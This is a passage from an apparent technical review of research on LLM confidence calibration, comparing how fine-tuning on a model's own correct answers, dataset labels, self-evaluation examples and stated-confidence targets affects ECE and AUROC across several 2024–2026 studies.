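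Filtering for correct answers can also miss changes in how a model reasons. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers told five models to reason without expressing any doubt, kept 800 correct solutions from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own set. All five then did worse on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The strongest model's score fell from 80% to 43%, and another's fell from 50% to 30%. Although every training answer was correct, the models seem to have lost a habit of expressing doubt that helped them notice and correct mistakes. The experiment did not measure calibration, but *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that training which suppresses expressions of doubt may lead models to give more wrong answers with unwarranted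 confidence.

### Adding lessons in self-evaluation

Xie and colleagues obtained the most impressive calibration result in this area. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data included the model's own correct answers and two other kinds of example, which probably account for most of the improvement.

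For four classification tasks, such as yes-or-no questions and sorting news articles by topic, the team used the datasets' own labels. They used the model's own answers only for GSM8K, the set of simple math problems, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On GSM8K, they sampled solutions and kept the first with the right final answer. On TriviaQA, they sampled until a response contained an accepted answer.

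The remaining examples taught self-evaluation. Each showed the model a question with one of its own answers, which could be right or wrong, and trained it to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. The team used the same question to measure confidence on GSM8K and TriviaQA:

confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

On the classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the allowed labels. The figures below are averages of the paper's results for each of the two groups. TriviaQA counts twice because the team tested it with and without supporting documents.

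| Tasks | ECE before | ECE after SFT | ECE after reinforcement learning | AUROC before | AUROC after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classification tasks | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.139 | 0.795 | 0.857 |
| GSM8K and TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.049 | 0.131 | 0.822 | 0.910 |
| All seven | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.879 |

The classification tasks account for about 63% of the total fall in ECE, and their training answers came from the datasets without a correctness filter. The other 37% comes from the model's Yes-or-No judgments, which the self-evaluation examples trained directly. The team did not train a version without those examples, so we cannot tell whether the model's own correct answers improved calibration.

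Training on the self-evaluation examples made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. Before training, the model gave essentially 100% confidence to the most confident 60% of its TriviaQA answers, although accuracy within that group ranged from 45% to 94%. It gave almost no confidence to the bottom tenth, of which 16.5% were right. After training, average confidence rose gradually from 12% in the lowest tenth to 94% in the highest, while accuracy rose from 5% to 98%. A model could hardly learn to distinguish likely correct answers from likely wrong ones using only correct examples.

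This mattered in a system that searched for documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from under 2% to more than 83% with the fine-tuned model, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

Models may also judge their own answers too generously. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. Training on the model's own mistakes, marked as wrong, could correct this bias, which is another benefit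 that a correctness filter does not provide.

The same data did much less for calibration under reinforcement learning, and the self-evaluation examples offer a simple explanation. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model says "Yes" with probability p. Its chance of earning the reward for a correct verdict is

0.7 · p + 0.3 · (1 − p)

This is 0.58 if p is 70% and 0.70 if p is 100%, so the model does best by always saying "Yes". The cross-entropy loss is lowest when p is 70%. The two methods therefore favor different levels of confidence, even on the same questions.

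Training on the model's own correct answers did protect its accuracy. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while the full training run with the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. On TriviaQA without documents, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

The TriviaQA examples are "hard but reliable" in the looser sense, since sampling until an answer is right includes questions the model usually gets wrong. The team measured only the model's Yes-or-No judgments on this task, so the results do not show how training on those examples affected its token-probability confidence.

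### Repeated training without an answer key

Sumit and colleagues ran five rounds of self-training without filtering for correctness, starting each round from the latest model. They tested the original model and the five later versions on the same 600 multiple-choice questions. They removed the model's general preference for some option letters over others before using the letters to measure confidence.

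The original model was right 57% of the time with an average confidence of 96%. Almost any change that lowers such a model's confidence will reduce its ECE, whether or not the confidence becomes more useful. The team therefore fitted a temperature of about 10.5 to the original model and applied it to the later versions. If a later model's average confidence then differed from its accuracy, training had changed the calibration.

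By this measure, training added the 4.9 points of overconfidence mentioned earlier. Without the temperature, ECE rose by only 1.5 points, because average confidence had little room to increase. AUROC hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 87% to 80% on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident. AUROC can miss this drop because it gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers.

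Part of the rise in confidence was self-reinforcing. The sampling procedure ignored the least likely tokens, so it always chose the top token if that token had a probability of at least 95%. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% by the end. As the model grew more confident, its new training answers became less varied, which made it even more confident.

Keeping the more confident half of the answers in each round made the model's confidence minus its accuracy about five points higher than keeping a random half did. This difference is suggestive but uncertain, because the confident half was tested in only one run and the three runs with a random half had a standard deviation of about two points. AUROC was almost the same, at 0.725 and 0.721, so the selection mainly changed the overall level of confidence.

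Nobody trained on the less confident half, which would test the claim about hard examples more directly. Filtering for correctness alone might act more like the selection that made calibration worse. The model tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, so removing the wrong answers leaves a more confident set. Choosing the least confident of the right answers might offset this, but the experiment neither filtered for correctness nor selected for low confidence.

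Training on two different samples per question, with unlikely tokens left in the sampling distribution, raised AUROC to 0.742 and left the model 6.9 points underconfident. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also often uses several samples per question, but after filtering for correctness, they all have the same final answer. If the improvement came from seeing different answers to the same question, filtering would remove much of it.

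*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports rising overconfidence under repeated self-improvement, but most of its experiment involved no training. Two models answered multiple-choice questions, then wrote feedback on their own answers and revised them over several rounds. ECE tended to rise, and high-confidence answers became less accurate. The models had no answer key, so their revisions could introduce mistakes as easily as fix them.

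In the same paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models for five passes on an outside dataset of corrected answers. Fine-tuning improved both accuracy and ECE for Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model, but made both worse for a newer reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that the dataset suited the weaker model better. The effect of fine-tuning can therefore depend on the starting model, but the experiment did not train models on their own correct answers. Recalibrating after all the rounds of revision gave a much lower ECE than recalibrating beforehand, because later revisions changed the model's confidence again.

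### Dataset labels and better-informed teachers

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on 500 commonsense questions and on 500 content-moderation examples. Supervised fine-tuning used the datasets' correct labels without reasoning, while the reinforcement learning models reasoned before answering.

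On the commonsense questions, ECE was 17–30% before training, 6–9% after supervised fine-tuning, and 15–24% after reinforcement learning. The improvement from supervised fine-tuning carried over to OpenBookQA, where ECE fell from 7–19% to under 5%. On the moderation task, AUROC also rose for all three models, from 0.67–0.72 to 0.78–0.84. These gains reflect more than lower average confidence, but the training data included questions the models got wrong.

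The contrast with reinforcement learning is partly a contrast between answering directly and answering after reasoning. When the original models reasoned first, at least 97% of their sampled answers to the commonsense questions had a final-token probability above 99%. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer in at least 92% of cases, usually with a probability close to 100%. The final-token probability therefore seems to reflect which answer the reasoning supports, not how likely that answer is to be right. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct reasoning might not fix this problem.

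Teachers with extra information create another kind of selection. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher provides target probabilities for each token. In the experiments, the teacher was the same model given extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on whether the answer was right. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the confidence score at the end of the answer.

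Suppose the student solves 30% of a set of questions, while the teacher, with the solution in view, gets 95% right. A stated confidence of 95% is reasonable for the teacher but far too high for the student. Zhang and colleagues express the bias as

average of [teacher's chance of success − student's chance of success] > 0

and show that it holds whenever the extra information helps. This resembles the problem with a correctness filter, since in both cases the training data reflects success that the deployed model will not always have.

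Stated confidence did rise in their results, but calibration usually did not get worse. On science questions, one form of distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 90% to 97%, but accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%. Overconfidence therefore fell from 59 points to 48, and ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486. Confidence rose and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons, although the paper describes distillation as widening that gap.

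Distillation did sometimes make confidence less useful for finding errors. On a test of software tool use, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties. Average confidence was 99.6%, so most pairs were probably ties and AUROC may have been closer to 0.5, but a user could still learn almost nothing from the model's confidence about which answers were wrong.

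The team then kept the teacher's guidance on how to answer but replaced the confidence score with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded. On science questions, ECE fell further, from 0.486 to 0.266, while accuracy stayed about the same. Like Xie and colleagues' self-evaluation examples, the new targets drew on the student's failures.

### Why the results differ

Fine-tuning improves calibration in some of these experiments and harms it in others. Differences in the training data and in how researchers measured the models' confidence explain much of the disagreement.

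| Experiment | Confidence at the start | Training answers | Confidence measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, classification | Too high | Dataset labels | Label probability | ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.022 |
| Xie and colleagues, GSM8K and TriviaQA | Too high on average | Own correct answers, plus right and wrong answers to judge | Yes-or-No judgment | ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.049 |
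| Yaldiz and colleagues, commonsense | Too high | Dataset labels | Probability of the answer letter | ECE fell to between 0.06 and 0.09 |
| Sumit and colleagues, standard loop | Corrected with a temperature | Own answers, unchecked | Probability of the option letter | 4.9 points overconfident |
| Sumit and colleagues, mixed data | Corrected with a temperature | Half own answers, half dataset answers | Probability of the option letter | 19.0 points underconfident |
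| Zhang and colleagues, science, Qwen3-8B | Too high | Own answers, guided by a better-informed teacher | Stated confidence | Confidence rose, but ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486 |

None of these experiments trains a model only on its own correct answers and then measures the probability it gives to its answers on new questions. The experiments with the largest improvements all include cases the model got wrong, either through dataset labels or through self-evaluation. This fits the prediction that cross-entropy training favors calibrated probabilities only if the data includes the model's failures. The evidence is therefore much stronger for supervised fine-tuning in general than for fine-tuning on correct answers.

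The same training can appear to improve or worsen calibration, depending on the model's initial confidence. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with answers from the dataset, ECE fell by 7.2 points if they left the model's original overconfidence in place. From a calibrated start, the same training made the model 19 points underconfident. The other studies that improved calibration also began with overconfident models, so some of their gains may come from a general fall in confidence. The argument for hard but reliable examples is that they correct underconfidence, which these experiments hardly test.

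Longer training on the same answers tends to raise confidence. In the self-training loop, the model ended up 1.7 points underconfident with one pass per round and 4.9 points overconfident with two. Xie and colleagues trained for at most about one and a half passes. Yaldiz and colleagues allowed five, but with 500 examples and a batch size of 32 this was only about 80 updates. Both runs may have been too short to produce the kind of overconfidence that Wang and colleagues saw with known data. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test set to choose the best version of each model, so their results may look better than they would on new questions.

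Training on a model's own correct answers disturbs its existing skills less than training on dataset labels, as the GSM8K results suggest, because those answers are close to what it would write anyway. But if they are the only training data, the questions the model fails are left out. Dataset labels include those questions, though unfamiliar solutions can make the model less accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this trade-off by training the reasoning and answers only on correct responses and the stated confidence on all responses, with equal weight on the two parts.

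The kind of confidence measured also matters, even within a single answer. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct solutions written by a larger model and compared the result with versions trained by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. They scored confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This score is not a probability of being right, so it can be used to measure discrimination but not calibration.

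Before the models began reasoning, the score's average AUROC for predicting which problems they would solve was 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.32 after reinforcement learning and 0.64 after distillation. During reasoning, supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful signal. Stopping the fine-tuned model's least confident attempts early raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 19% to 27% while using 30% of the tokens.

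The order changed again once the solutions were complete. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote among the most confident 10%. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the reinforcement learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. Three of the four tests were small competition sets, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, training on correct solutions seems to have made confidence more useful during reasoning and less useful before it, so two studies that each measured only one of these could reach opposite conclusions.

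## Experiments that teach a model to state its confidence

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model on answers, and any change in its confidence was a side effect. Researchers can also train stated confidence directly. Typically, the model answers each training question several times, often ten, and a program checks the answers against a key to get the question's pass rate. The researchers then fine-tune the model to respond to the question with one of its own answers and a percentage based on the pass rate. If a model names the capital of Australia correctly in seven of ten attempts, the target response might be "Canberra, 70%". After training, the model gives a percentage with its first answer, so a user does not have to sample ten answers.

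Because the percentage reflects how hard the question is for the model, a training set filtered to contain only correct answers could still teach low confidence, as long as some of those answers have low percentages. Whether any of these remain after filtering depends on the model and the questions.

### An earlier case for grading wrong answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argued that a model needs to be trained on its own mistakes, labeled as mistakes. They had six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and graded the answers. They then fine-tuned each model to predict "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer was right, and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. As with written percentages, a training set of only right answers would teach the model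 to be certain every time.

On questions from 57 subjects, the trained models had better calibration and discrimination than the same models had when prompted for their confidence. Training on about 1,000 graded examples helped nearly as much as training on 20,000.

To find out what the models had learned, the team replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so only the question could help predict the label. The resulting confidence was clearly worse, but still about as good as that of a small classifier trained on the original answers without changing the model's weights. This suggests that the training partly teaches which kinds of question a model tends to fail, which a model cannot learn from a dataset without failures.

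One detail of the training procedure affected calibration as much as the data did. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. With the same training examples, average ECE was 10.8% with the penalty and 29.9% without it, while AUROC barely changed (0.716 and 0.702).

### A filter that removed the low percentages

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tested a correctness filter on the questions used to train a model to state its confidence. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for a question was 5% if none of the ten answers were right, 25% if two were, and 95% if all ten were. To avoid training the model on false answers, the filter kept a question only if the model's most common answer was correct. Cacioli registered the procedure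 and the conditions for success before collecting the data.

The filter kept 1,107 questions. The model had answered 963 of these correctly all ten times, so at least 87% of the training examples had a target of 95%. A model can fit such data very well by writing 95% for every question.

The fine-tuned model did almost exactly that on 1,000 new trivia questions. It gave near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of its answers, and AUROC fell to about chance. Under the registered rules, this result meant the project should stop. Cacioli then ran an exploratory test, repeating the training with all 2,000 questions, including 893 whose most common answer was wrong.

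| | Original model | Trained on filtered questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Share of answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

As a control, Cacioli shuffled the percentages among the questions and trained another copy of the model on them. The answers and format were unchanged, but this copy's AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each percentage to the right question. Cacioli's intervals exclude zero for both changes in AUROC, but the differences printed with them (−0.052 and +0.168) do not match those in the table (−0.045 and +0.220).

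The filter did not reduce the loss of accuracy either, which was 7.6 points with the filter and 7.5 without it. The false answers in the full training set therefore probably did not cause the loss.

Cacioli calls the failure a label-entropy collapse, meaning that the targets hardly varied after filtering. The filter removed all 729 questions that the model never got right, and with them nearly all the low targets. This lack of variation explains the result better than the correctness of the remaining answers does. A different set of right answers, with targets spread from 10% to 95%, might have taught the model something.

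This experiment therefore tests examples that are reliable but mostly easy. The filter kept questions that the model usually answered correctly. At most 144 of these, or 7% of the original 2,000, could be hard but reliable in the strict sense, because the model got the rest right every time. If other small models have similarly polarised pass rates, researchers may need a very large pool of questions to collect enough hard but reliable examples.

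### What the unfiltered run learned

Cacioli measured only discrimination in the exploratory run, but the output was so simple that we can work out its calibration too. The model wrote 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. That gives about 384 right and 114 wrong answers at 95%, and 110 right and 384 wrong ones at 5%. The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is

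(384 / 494) · (384 / 498) = 0.60

They tie 35% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.774, the AUROC in the table.

The model was 17.3 points underconfident when it wrote 5% and 17.9 points overconfident when it wrote 95%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.18. The original model was right 57% of the time but was almost always near maximum confidence, so its ECE must have been about 0.4. With the filter, confidence stayed just as high but accuracy fell, so ECE must have risen to nearly 0.5.

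After the unfiltered run, the model's average confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, because underconfidence at 5% offset overconfidence at 95%. The training had taught the model to sort its answers into two groups, but the percentages it gave them were too extreme. Applying a single fitted temperature of about 2.4 would turn 5% into 23% and 95% into 77%, which would remove almost all the remaining calibration error without changing AUROC.

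Among questions of medium difficulty, the model's confidence ranked right and wrong answers less well than before, and among the hardest questions the change was too uncertain to interpret. This fits the training data, in which 85% of the questions had either no right answers or ten. The model may have learned features that mark a trivia question as easy or impossible, without learning to estimate its chance of success on the questions in between.

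To judge how much information the percentages captured, Cacioli compares them with the number of right answers in ten attempts, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But that count requires the answer key, so it can't be used when the answer is unknown. A fairer comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and the best one reached 0.837 on the original model. The activations therefore contained more information about the model's errors than its percentages did, even after the successful run.

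Performance also improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that was absent from the training data. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. Training on 2,000 trivia questions probably did not teach a small model so much about law or physics. The gain may owe more to format than to confidence, since the fine-tuned model wrote its answers in a different format that required a different program to read them, and the copy with shuffled targets gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

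These results come from one small model and one random seed. Because accuracy fell, the higher AUROC may partly reflect changes in the model's answers as well as in how well it judged them. Cacioli suggests separating these effects by training the model to repeat its original answer exactly and add a percentage.

### Balancing the targets

If a model writes only 5% or 95% because nearly all its targets were 5% or 95%, a natural remedy is to even out the targets. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* introduces a method called CalibSFT that does this. The team used Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. They sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 mathematics questions and gave each response the target

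target = 0.5 · q + 0.5 · y

where q is the question's pass rate and y is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right responses get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The average over all 50 responses is still 40%.

The pass rate separates easy questions from hard ones but gives every response to a question the same target. Mixing in each response's correctness gives right responses higher targets than wrong ones. Correctness alone would allow only targets of 0% and 100%. In a comparison on a smaller dataset, the mixture gave an AUROC of 0.797, against 0.733 for pass rates alone and 0.681 for correctness alone.

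Even with this formula, 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The team therefore drew the same number of responses for each of the 100 possible targets, which gave 34,900 training examples. This balancing reduced the share of the trained model's stated confidences at the extremes from 75.56% to 14.49%.

Balancing had little effect on the quality of the model's confidence. ECE improved from 0.164 to 0.142, but the Brier score worsened from 0.166 to 0.173, and AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.799. The paper presents these as results on one set of held-out questions, but the balanced model's figures match its averages over eight benchmarks, so the comparison may not be exact. The wider range of percentages was mainly meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which can reward a percentage only if the model sometimes writes it. Starting one such method, RLCR, from the CalibSFT model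 lowered the final ECE from 0.145 to 0.086.

Balancing also biases the model's confidence towards 50%, unless the model can tell its right responses from its wrong ones. For questions with a pass rate of 80%, right responses have a target of 90% and wrong ones have a target of 40%. Right responses are four times as common in the original data, so the average target is 80%, which matches the pass rate. Balancing draws equally from every target, and only responses to these questions have targets of 90% or 40%, so it draws as many wrong responses as right ones. This lowers the average target for these questions to 65%. For questions with a pass rate of 20%, balancing raises the average target from 20% to 35%.

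Questions that the model always solves keep their target of 100%, but they make up only 1% of the training examples, so we would expect the trained model to be underconfident on easy tests. This happened on GSM8K, where the model got 94.6% of the questions right but its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. With accuracy that high, most of that error must be underconfidence. On the harder 2025 AIME, where the model got about 36% right, ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.066.

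The average over the eight mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.344 to 0.142, but the training would have made calibration worse for a developer whose users mostly ask easy questions.

### Training confidence on right answers alone

One version of the CalibSFT experiments comes close to testing the claim about hard but reliable examples. The team varied which responses taught the model to reason and which taught it to state its confidence, then averaged the results over the eight mathematics benchmarks.

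| Responses that taught reasoning and answers | Responses that taught confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| None | All | 43.6% | 0.746 | 0.174 |
| All | All | 58.5% | 0.767 | 0.169 |
| Right ones only | Right ones only | 59.9% | 0.776 | 0.170 |
| Right ones only | All | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 |

Training on right responses alone halved ECE and raised AUROC. The targets probably explain the sharp contrast with Cacioli's filtered run. In the CalibSFT data, right responses have targets from 51% to 100%, depending on the question's pass rate, and balancing spreads them evenly over that range. The model could not fit these examples by writing the same number every time, so it had to learn which questions were harder.

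This is some of the best evidence for the claim, read loosely. The examples were correct, and about half came from questions that the model failed at least half the time. But the target percentages also gave the model information about those failures, which training on correct answers alone would not have done. The targets were also too high for many of the questions. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, every right response to it has a target of 60%. The original model was so overconfident that even these targets lowered its confidence, but they could have made a well-calibrated model overconfident.

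Adding the wrong responses to the confidence training improved ECE by a further 0.028 and AUROC by 0.023. Each version seems to have been trained only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Still, the result agrees with Cacioli's. Wrong responses help a model learn to state its confidence, whether or not they help it learn to answer.

Another comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows how much the results depend on the confidence targets used in training. It tested several ways of setting the targets on 2,700 questions that the model had answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. One approach, taken from an earlier method called SaySelf, used only right responses and based each target on how many of ten responses closely resembled it in wording and content. This made the model worse, lowering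 its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.577 and raising its Brier score from 0.332 to 0.394. Training with CalibSFT's targets on both right and wrong responses gave an AUROC of 0.797 and a Brier score of 0.177.

SaySelf's version was also trained for half as many steps, so the comparison is imperfect. But calibration did not improve even though the questions were moderately difficult and the responses were correct. Correct responses to difficult questions are evidently not enough if the confidence percentages attached to them are poor.

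### Evening out consistency

Researchers can also favour hard questions without checking whether the answers are right. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B and measured consistency, the share of the ten that matched the most common answer. Perfect consistency was far more frequent than any other level, so they removed questions until the most common level was at most 20% more frequent than the next. The resulting training set had a larger share of questions on which the model was unsure and often wrong.

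Each model was trained to give its most common answer, right or wrong, and its confidence as a percentage. The target percentage was the accuracy of all the answers with the same consistency, plus a little random noise. For example, if GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answer eight times out of ten on some questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and that answer was right only 35% of the time, the target would be about 35%.

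| Test, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, not in training | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA, not in training | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench, not in training | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

In the first three rows, the team trained a separate copy of the model for each test. The last three rows show one copy trained on all three subjects together. Accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments, even though many of the training answers were wrong. Teaching a model to state its confidence therefore does not always lower its accuracy, although it did in Cacioli's experiment.

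Nearly half of the calibration gain depended on the answer key. When Steyvers and colleagues used consistency as the target, ECE on the first three tests was 0.31, 0.37 and 0.23, while AUROC was about the same as with the corrected targets. Either way, the model had learned to distinguish its more consistent answers from its less consistent ones, but it needed information about its errors to give them accurate percentages.

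The random noise increased the number of different percentages the model used on TriviaQA from 12 to 81, but made no measurable difference to ECE or AUROC. CalibSFT's balancing likewise made the model's stated confidence more varied without making it more informative.

Removing questions by consistency is safer than removing them by correctness, because it leaves the accuracy at each level of consistency unchanged. A target of 35% is still right for answers of that kind. But removing questions this way can still cause underconfidence if the model only partly recognises how consistent its answers are. Suppose two groups of questions look alike to the model. It gets 90% of one group right and 30% of the other, and the first group is four times as large, so its overall accuracy is 78%. If the researcher makes the groups equal in size, accuracy in the training set is 60%. The model will then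 learn to write 60% for both groups and will be 18 points underconfident on ordinary questions.

The results on the training subjects could not reveal this problem, because the team evened out those test sets too. This also partly explains the very high starting errors. GPT-4.1-mini mostly stated confidences between 85% and 95%, so an ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K means it got at most about a fifth of the selected questions right. The study has no version without the evening-out, so we don't know whether favouring less consistent questions helped.

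The team also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This did not improve the confidence percentages the models wrote for single questions, and training them to write percentages did not improve their choices. Training on both tasks together lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on the unfamiliar tests to between 0.13 and 0.15.

### What carries over to new subjects

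Unlike GPT-4.1-mini, the CalibSFT model became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence outside the subject of its training. On eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, its AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, although its ECE improved from 0.469 to 0.255. Training had made the model less confident in general, which lowered its ECE because it was usually overconfident on those tests.

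In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. A linear probe trained together with LoRA weights made the prediction, so it was not stated confidence. The test questions covered topics absent from the training set. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation for the probe was 0.73.

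The predictions seemed to draw on both the model's actual accuracy on similar questions and its output consistency, which here means how strongly its probabilities favour a single option. These two signals differ most when a model is confident and wrong.

On medical questions, the learned confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions it reliably got wrong, and its learned confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. On arithmetic questions, learned confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were new, but they were much more similar to the training questions than the medical ones were.

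Yax and colleagues tested every model on every dataset to check whether distance from the training data was responsible. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but output consistency on medical and general academic questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the learned confidence was to output consistency. The models' confidence also began to track output consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

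A model's sense of which questions it finds hard mostly carries over to new subjects, while its knowledge of where it is reliable applies mainly to questions similar to the training data. Training on hard but reliable examples from one subject might therefore teach a model to express doubt when its probabilities are spread out, which could help in other subjects. It would help much less with confident errors, which users most need to know about. Training on failures from one subject has the same limit, so a developer would need graded examples from each subject that matters.

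The finding may not extend to larger models or models that reason before answering, because Yax and colleagues tested models of modest size that answered directly. Kapoor and colleagues also found better transfer across subjects, with similar results in subjects that were common and rare in their training data. But their data came from 16 datasets, so fewer of the test questions were truly unfamiliar.

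### When the model gets nearly everything right

As models improve, researchers may struggle to find questions with known answers that a model still fails. Without such questions, even a mixed training set contains few failures. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried to create failures on easy questions by temporarily damaging the model.

The researchers collected 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions on which each of three models was more than 90% accurate. They damaged the models using either dropout, which randomly switches off part of a model's computation, or unlearning, which trains a model to give lower probability to answers it has learned. They then trained a linear probe on a damaged model's activations to predict whether its answers were right, and used the probe to measure the original model's confidence without changing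 that model's answers.

As a baseline, they trained a probe on the undamaged model in the same way. They left some mistakes in the probe's training data, because a probe that had seen only right answers would have been too easy to beat. The table shows ECE for probes that read the model's activations after it answered. ARC-Easy contains grade-school science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level ones.

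| Model | Test | Baseline | Dropout | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA (hard) | 0.551 | 0.179 | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.066 |
| Phi-4 | GPQA (hard) | 0.399 | 0.237 | 0.294 |
| Phi-4 | ARC-Easy | 0.008 | 0.181 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 12B | GPQA (hard) | 0.610 | 0.533 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC-Easy | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.099 |

The baseline probes were well calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones, as we would expect if a model learned its confidence almost entirely from questions it answers correctly. Both kinds of damage, dropout and unlearning, reduced the error on GPQA in all three models. Across the three models, two hard tests and two probe positions, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons and unlearning in 10.

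Dropout worsened the Brier score on the easy test in five of six comparisons, while unlearning improved it or left it unchanged in five of six. Most of the gain on hard questions came from lower confidence rather than better discrimination. AUROC on the hard tests fell in half of the comparisons with dropout and in eight of 12 with unlearning. Hager and colleagues compare the effect to rescaling a model's confidence after training, except that their method needs no hard questions to fit the scale.

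They also trained the probe to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, a source of uncertainty that required far fewer resources. This improved the Brier score in only eight of 12 comparisons and often made AUROC considerably worse. Learning to recognise unclear wording did little to help the probe recognise when the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

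## Indirect evidence from selecting hard examples for other purposes

Researchers often select hard examples for reasons other than calibration, such as reducing labelling or training a model with less data, and a few of them also measured calibration. Most of this work is evidence only about the effect of difficulty, not reliability, because the answers came from annotators or datasets, whether or not the model could have produced them.

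### Hard examples in the prompt

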